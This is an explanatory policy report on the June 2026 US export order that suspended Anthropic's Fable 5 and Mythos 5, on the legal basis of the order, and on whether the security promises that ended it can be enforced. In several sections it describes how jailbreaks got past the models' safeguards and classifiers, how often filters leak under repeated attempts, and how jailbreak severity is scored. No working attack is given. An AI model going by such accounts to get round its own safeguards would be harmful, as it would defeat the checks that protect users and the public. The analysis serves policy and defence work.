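# Government Conditions on Releasing Frontier AI Models, and Whether Developers' Security Promises Can Be Enforced

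## What it means to make a model's release depend on a security promise

On 30 June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. The controls, which forbade giving the models to foreign persons without a government licence, had led Anthropic to withdraw both on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic "has agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

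A commitment is a developer's promise to do something, whether or not the law can compel it. A release condition is something a government requires or obtains before it lets a developer offer a model, or offer it again. The June letter linked a model's release to security commitments. Governments in the European Union and China also attach security duties to powerful AI models, but by other means.

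The sentence in the letter does not define what would count as breaking the promise. If an outside researcher finds a new way to misuse Fable 5 a month later, it is unclear whether Anthropic has failed to "detect" a risk if it looked hard and missed it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has broken the promise if its engineers knew of the flaw and took six weeks to fix it, or judged it trivial and left it alone. Deciding these cases requires some knowledge of how the models work and how promises work.

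### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The term is ordinarily used loosely, but lawyers at McDermott report in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that three US agencies must now set an official threshold for a "covered frontier model" through classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities.

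What a government can do about a release depends heavily on how the developer gives people access to the model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it uses to turn a request into an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, but the distinction that matters most for release conditions is between hosted access and open weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines.

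A company that hosts a model can cut off access to it, as Anthropic did in June. The export order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A host can also push a repair to every user at once.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights or make users install an update. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a saved copy. Users can also strip out the safeguards by retraining the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". A promise to "address" risks after release therefore offers much less protection for an open-weight model, because old copies would keep running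 even if the developer found the flaw and published a good fix. A government that wants to impose a condition on such a model has to do so before the weights are released.

Switching off a hosted model also restricts access to its capabilities for only a limited time. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a downloadable model may fairly soon be able to do whatever a hosted model can do today.

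### Safeguards, jailbreaks and software flaws

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a model. Safeguards alone can determine who gets access to a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

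Fable 5 has several layers of safeguards. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous, and it studies patterns of use afterwards for signs of abuse. Classifiers can miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones. To miss fewer dangerous requests, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but also blocks ordinary programmers' requests more often.

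A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin, where the answers would do little harm anyway. A narrow harmful one unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic rates every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. It had an obvious interest in that rating, though the scale itself seems sensible. Because jailbreaks vary so much in severity, their number alone is weak evidence of whether a developer has kept a security promise.

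No serious developer promises that its model can't be jailbroken. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate against models released up to August 2025, even though developers had improved their defences. The harder problem is that the industry has no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity, and governments have no agreed threshold for acting. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Until developers and governments accept a scale like this, honest people can disagree about whether a given jailbreak is a "security risk" at all.

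The disagreement is sharpest over software flaws. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Frontier models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A hospital's security team trying to fix a flaw in its system and a criminal trying to break in through it do the same work until they find the flaw, and they may type the same request. Defenders do benefit from these abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that hunts for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

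This makes it harder to define "address". A developer can nearly always reduce the risk of misuse by blocking more requests, but doing so also makes the model less useful to defenders. The new classifier Anthropic trained to stop the jailbreak behind the June order also flagged more harmless coding requests. A regulator who looked only at the blocked attacks would call that a success, but might be less sure after asking defenders such as the hospital how the change affected their work.

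### Three routes to a release condition

A government can set a condition on a release through a licence or order, a statute, or an informal request backed by leverage. Leverage here means pressure the government can apply without proving a breach, such as restoring a ban or withholding contracts.

The June case began with an order under US export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that it does not publish them. Once the requirement is in place, the company wants it lifted, and the government can set conditions for doing so. This route is fast, since the order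 took effect at once, but it is open to legal challenge. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), call it novel to treat remote access to a model as an export, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order. If the department lacked the power to impose the ban, its power to demand a promise in return for lifting it also seems weaker.

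A statute, by contrast, sets the duty in advance for every developer that fits its definition, and can name the enforcing agency and the penalty. Passing one is slow, but developers can read the rule before they build anything. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. These laws are still exceptions. Bengio and colleagues described most risk management by AI developers as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law.

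The informal request leaves the smallest written record. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 models because the US government asked it to, and offered them first to a small group of vetted partners. The executive order that President Trump had signed that month expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing or permit system for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but its rival had lost two models to a government letter two weeks earlier, and OpenAI very likely knew that. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by lawyers at Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form", which seems right.

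Companies also put informal pressure on governments. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how a few last-minute calls in May stalled an executive order on the same subject, even though the order already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

In practice the routes mix, as in the June episode, which started as an order, moved to bargaining and ended as a promise. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, objects to this run of "deal-by-deal reactions" with no clear standard and no public explanation. The government could reply that it faced a threat and had no better tool, and Mayer Brown notes that acting by letter does not rule out more tailored controls later. A deal struck in two weeks may have been the best available and still have produced a promise with no way to measure whether it is kept.

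### Promises of a result, a procedure or an effort

Whether anyone can measure compliance with a promise depends largely on the type of promise, a long-standing concern in contract law. *Chapter 5* of UNIDROIT's model rules for international commercial contracts separates a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A builder who undertakes to finish a storehouse before 31 December has promised a result. If the storehouse isn't finished by then, the builder is in breach however hard they worked, unless events beyond anyone's control prevented it.

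A distributor that promises its "best efforts" to expand sales has promised only to try, so poor sales do not prove a breach. A judge must ask what a reasonable firm of the same kind would have done in the same circumstances, and will expect more from a specialist than from a beginner.

UNIDROIT concedes that these two types do not cover every situation, and for security it helps to add a third, the promise to follow a procedure. UNIDROIT (2004) gives an example, though to make a different point, in which a firm agrees to carry out the yearly maintenance of all the lifts in an office building on 15 October. A lawyer might class this as a promise of a result, since the visit either happens or it doesn't. The tenants care about having lifts that work, though, and the firm has not promised that. If a cable frays in November, the firm may still have kept its promise in full.

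The promise to "proactively detect and address security risks" names no procedure, so it promises either a result or effort. One of UNIDROIT's tests for doubtful wording suggests effort. Under that test, the more risk a task normally carries, the less likely it is that anyone meant to guarantee the outcome. In UNIDROIT's example, a space agency that undertakes to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed owes diligence rather than success. Finding every jailbreak in a frontier model is surely less likely to succeed than such a launch. The comparison is only a guide, because UNIDROIT's rules are for commercial contracts and a letter from a cabinet secretary may not be a contract at all. Effort is also hard to judge here because there is hardly a "reasonable firm of the same kind" to compare a developer with. Only a handful of companies build such models, and their safeguards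 differ widely.

A government could set firmer conditions. It could require a result, such as a classifier blocking a named jailbreak in 99% of attempts, which a tester could check in an afternoon. It could also require a procedure, such as giving government testers each new model a fixed number of weeks before the public, and the dates would show whether the developer complied. But firmer conditions cover less. A developer can pass the 99% test on the known jailbreak and still be highly vulnerable to one that nobody has thought of, a risk the vaguer wording is at least meant to cover.

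### Six questions to ask of any security promise

1. **Who is bound?** It may be one company, every developer above a threshold, or also the cloud firms that resell the model.
2. **To do what?** "Security risks" could mean jailbreaks. It could equally mean theft of the weights, which would turn a hosted model into something close to an open-weight one.
3. **To what standard?** This is where the difference between result, procedure and effort does its work.
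4. **By when?** Where a contract fixes no date, UNIDROIT requires performance "within a reasonable time", and if the need is urgent that can mean almost immediately. It also matters when the duty ends, if it ever does.
5. **Who checks?** The candidates include the developer itself, a paid outside auditor, and a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.
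6. **What follows a breach?** The answer may be a fine, a court order, a new ban, bad press or nothing.

A security promise is enforceable if a party with the power to impose a consequence can establish that the developer broke it. That party is often not the one who was harmed. In one of UNIDROIT's illustrations, a factory promises the local sewage company that it will not discharge certain waste, then breaks the promise and blocks the sewer. A neighbour who suffers damage has no claim under the contract, because the promise was not made for the neighbour's benefit. A business that loses data to an attacker using a jailbroken model could be in much the same position if it could rely only on a developer's promise to the Commerce Department.

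Reputation can push a developer to keep its promise without any official's involvement, because customers and staff can leave a company they think has broken its word. Bengio and colleagues count reputation, along with law and commerce, among the pressures on frontier developers to release their models safely. But outsiders can respond only to what they can see, and they see little of a developer's search for flaws in its own model.

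Leverage differs from the other mechanisms because a government can use it without showing that the developer did anything wrong. The government can act on suspicion, or because the politics have changed. Leverage is therefore quick to use, and it can give force to a promise too vague for a court to enforce. But keeping the promise does not fully protect the developer, which has reason to attend to what officials currently want, even if that differs from what it agreed to.

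## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

US officials were worried about Anthropic's models well before June. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, some of them 27 years old. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a later podcast in which David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" and "got everyone really worried" in Washington.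 Sacks is not sympathetic to the company, but Amodei himself wrote in June that the model had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity".

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer this level of ability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. On 9 June it decided that they were, and put Fable 5 on general sale. Classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Outside testers seeking a bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

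The US government may also have tested Fable 5 and approved its release before banning it. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials did both before the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two different accounts of what happened next. An administration official said officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat",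 and offered no details.

Sacks gave a fuller version on X the next day, writing that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* includes Sacks's explanation that Amodei did not think the jailbreak was a serious risk. The accounts are compatible on one point, that Anthropic did not take the models down when officials first asked. They differ on how long the company had and how much officials told it, and therefore on whether it had a fair chance to fix the jailbreak before the ban.

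In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Fable 5 was offline for everyone by about 10 p.m. because Anthropic had no quick way to tell American users from foreign ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic said it would comply but called the order a misunderstanding.

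### When a foreigner's access counts as an export

US export law covers technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa opened a file of controlled model weights in Anthropic's San Francisco office, the company would legally have exported the weights to India.

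The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which binds only the company it is addressed to. The department did not publish it, so the public learned its legal basis from the press, after Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited, section 744.22 of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code.

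Section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and Iran. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little hope of escaping the order by applying for licences. Its realistic way out was to persuade Lutnick to withdraw the order.

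Lutnick demanded a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide", not just to the countries in the rule, so ordinary users elsewhere lost access under a provision written with Russian and Chinese spies in mind. That breadth could be justified, because an intelligence officer is unlikely to sign up under his own name, and a company that can't check nationality can't tell him from an ordinary user. But Lutnick gave no evidence to support that argument. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reports that he cited the military-intelligence risk. Both descriptions seem fair, since he named the type of risk that the regulation requires but didn't explain which military uses the models would serve.

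The other provision concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. The version of section 4817 on Justia requires public notice and comment as part of identifying these technologies. It then lets the Commerce Secretary control them, including through interim controls, which the Secretary can impose by informing one person that a licence is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick the serious question of whether the government can skip the identification process and go straight to an interim control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered part of it at a House hearing in July. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it did not need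 their review (S&P Global, 2026).

All of this matters only if using a hosted model counts as an export, which is probably the order's weakest point. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS stated in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer with enough time can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review compares this to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a controlled release.

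Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. That theory would support a ban on certain answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls have not traditionally covered it.

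### The penalties and the courts

Even with good legal arguments, Anthropic had strong reasons to obey the order before challenging it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", which are severe under the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine for each violation is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the department can bar a company from exporting controlled items. If BIS treated access by 10,000 foreign customers as 10,000 violations, the civil fines could reach $3 billion. The department would have to hold a formal hearing before imposing a civil penalty, but few executives would want to risk criminal prosecution in the meantime.

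One part of the penalty section may matter for the promises Anthropic made later. It is unlawful to mislead the department in certain export-control dealings, and the statute treats a company's statements as "continuing in effect". Anyone who has made a statement to the department about an order must report a material change in the facts or in their intentions. A company that said it would run a testing programme, got an order lifted, and then quietly dropped the programme might have broken this duty even if the promise itself was not binding. The department would first have to show that the duty outlives the order, which is far from certain.

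Courts offer companies less protection against export-control decisions than against those of most agencies. A company that thinks a regulator has acted arbitrarily would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Congress has exempted export-control functions from that act's rules on public comment and judicial review, and the National Academies describe the same exemption in the export law of 1979. A judge would therefore have little room to consider whether the Amazon report justified a worldwide ban. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

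Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It claimed that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), and argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which sanctions law protects. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide and the law unsettled. An agency that lifts a doubtful order before a court rules on it can still threaten to use it again.

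### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and already known. In a longer account on 30 June, it also mentioned the exploit code and said it had given the same tasks to weaker models. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its own models that it tried.

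Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product, but its position has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

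The comparison is good evidence that the particular answers in the report did little harm, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because both strong and weak models can find easy flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed a better test. Testers would take unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using the bypassed Fable 5, while others tried with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the government's fear would look misplaced. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no "Mythos-level" abilities, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

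The government was worried about more than a handful of flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so the safeguards are most of what keeps the public from accessing the stronger product. Hostile experts might turn a small hole in them into a larger one within a month. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor reported fears about Chinese access, including that Chinese companies would copy the model through distillation. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and identified CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

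Outsiders can't check that evaluation because the government did not publish it. Anthropic said that by the night of the order, officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with the government. Anthropic disclosed much more, including the models it tested and the kind of output Amazon obtained, but it chose the comparison and the wording itself.

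The government gave no public criteria for lifting the ban. Some secrecy was reasonable, since publishing a working bypass gives it to attackers, but that doesn't explain the lack of public criteria. Just Security urged the department to say what steps would remove the threat and whether other companies' models might face the same treatment. The four House members also asked for the criteria and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

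### How the models came back

Talks began almost at once. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, present, and the two sides were in contact almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, a source told Reuters in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time".

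Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed under the ban. This makes some sense if the danger is foreign spies getting access to the models. The government could vet a list of 100 organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5, so for them it had to rely on the safeguards. It makes less sense as a response to the jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to provide a little of what Mythos 5 provides without a jailbreak.

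Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier while working with the government. By Anthropic's measurement, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result for one known technique, but the company gave no figure for variations on it. Even for the known technique, if exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might also notice someone making a hundred suspicious requests.

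When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user might get much the same help from it unless its own safeguards prevent this. Either the original answers were never dangerous, as Anthropic maintains, or the fix did less than the 99% figure suggests. The fix also causes more false alarms for ordinary programmers. Anthropic has promised to reduce these but did not say how many there are.

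CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no scores and doesn't describe the tests, so its statement is weak evidence about the new classifier. But if the government's own testers also thought highly of the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past, then a single flaw was enough to trigger a worldwide ban on an otherwise well-defended model.

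On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" and recorded security promises from Anthropic. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable. Not everyone who had been using Mythos 5 regained access. Although a licence was no longer necessary, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which further American and foreign partners could have the model.

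### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order is speed. On 12 June nobody could know how far the bypass might go, and the government got a potentially dangerous model offline within hours. Writing a regulation would have taken months. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026), sets out the government's case that export controls have always reached intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use tool they exist to govern. Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly", after Amodei had turned down a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

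Opponents mainly complain that the order lacked a standard. Every model on the market can be jailbroken to some degree, and Anthropic argued that a rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and thinks Congress needs to write a proper framework. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* accuses the administration of imposing the kind of mandatory clearance that the president's executive order had ruled out ten days earlier.

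Suspicion about the government's motive made this worse. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but the government could have answered that charge much more easily if it had published a standard.

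The harm to legitimate users is easier to establish. Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and customers such as Legion lost a model they had built products on. The order also covered the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been helping to find holes in Fable 5's safeguards, and any foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix them. A narrower order could have exempted both groups from the start, as the second letter did for Anthropic's staff two weeks later.

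The case for acting quickly seems reasonable for the first few days, when the government had a credible warning and little information. It grew less convincing each week the ban continued without a public explanation, especially once Anthropic had shown that weaker models could do the same tasks. The order did get Anthropic's attention. Within 18 days, the company trained a new classifier, accepted more false alarms and offered the government more access to its models. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could force the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict how far a model spreads, and that developers were now aware of it.

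## The promises in the Commerce Department's letter, clause by clause

Anthropic's promises in the letter of 30 June are all in one sentence, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post. The company agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to "work diligently" with officials on protocols, standards and releases for Fable, Mythos and "future models", and to tell the government about "any malicious activity".

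The sentence binds only Anthropic, not Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which offer Fable 5 through their clouds. It includes no deadlines, no end date, no one to check compliance, and no consequence for a breach. The rest of the letter may fill some of these gaps, but the passages Lutnick posted on X deal only with the end of the controls.

It's also unclear how much the promises contributed to ending the ban. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as given "in exchange" for dropping the licence requirement. Fox Business was more cautious, reporting that outsiders could not yet tell which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If the repaired classifier was enough on its own, the promises may have been mostly a courtesy.

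On the same day Anthropic published its own list of four commitments:

1. Give government testers early access to certain new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
2. Notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
3. Set aside teams and computing power for joint research.
4. Work with government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

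Some items on the list, such as the existence of a research team, are easier to check than anything in the letter. But the list is narrower than the letter in places, and those differences could determine whether Anthropic has broken its promises.

### Detecting and addressing security risks

Besides jailbreaks and the theft of weights, "security risks associated with the models" could include damage the models do on their own. Anthropic's list is mostly about misuse.

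The closest thing to a public definition of misuse is a post Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, which sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits or penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). They should allow many low-risk requests, though Anthropic admits they still block a large fraction, and they should allow harmless work such as debugging. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but not from finding the rest.

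A tester could check the model against that list. But Anthropic wrote the list and can revise it, so the company could turn a failure into a pass by moving a task from one class to another.

"Address" is harder to pin down, and the two sides had already disagreed about it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the June order on the company being unwilling to deal with the government's concerns. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report on it at Anthropic's invitation, unpaid. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests", and that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If that's right, a complete fix would hurt defenders. A sensible engineer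 might then "address" the risk by studying it and deciding to change nothing, which an official who had asked for a repair would probably call a refusal.

None of Anthropic's four commitments includes a deadline for fixing anything. Elsewhere in the same post, the company says that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one in active use against banks or power grids, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". This is a weak requirement, because Anthropic itself confirms the severity and then only has to begin a preliminary repair. Still, someone who knew the dates of the confirmation and the first mitigation could tell whether the company had waited.

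### A scale for jailbreaks

The parties need to agree on how severe a jailbreak is before they can say how fast a developer must fix it. The June post sketched four criteria for judging severity, and Anthropic's later post turned them into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

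*Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score goes to output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. *Ease of weaponization* is how easily an attacker could turn a known technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

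Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which an assessor can raise but not lower. This helps because a jailbreak that yields one devastating flaw in widely used software might get a modest total if it is narrow and secret.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be rated severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

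Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, the June jailbreak added no capability and would rate as merely informational on the scale, even though it led to a worldwide ban. The government would presumably object that the scale grades what a jailbreak has produced so far, while officials feared what experts might do with it in another month. Both concerns are reasonable, but only what a jailbreak has already produced is easy to measure.

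*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a rival proposal from the think tank CNAS, came out four days before the ban ended. Like Anthropic's draft, it uses four axes, but one of them is "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak survives a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. That seems a useful addition, since a serious cyberattack takes many steps. CNAS would also give the scoring to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each attack and try it on other developers' models. Anthropic's draft doesn't settle who decides the final score.

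By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, all of which appear in Anthropic's draft. Backing from competitors makes a scale more useful, but the Commerce Department could still act on a jailbreak that the industry rates as trivial.

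Even an agreed scale would not keep a promise precise for long, because attacks improve. CNAS recounts that in January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that testers had attacked 198,000 times over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a much stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A contract drafted in January might have treated 1,700 hours of failed attacks as proof of safety. Deciding whether to publish the tests makes drafting even harder, because publication shows attackers what the developer has checked, but without it the public has to trust the tester.

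### What a 99% filter stops

Percentages, such as the figure of over 99% that Anthropic reported for its new classifier, look like a way out of this vagueness.

But if a filter stops exactly 99% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63%, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To lower that chance to 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.95% of attempts.

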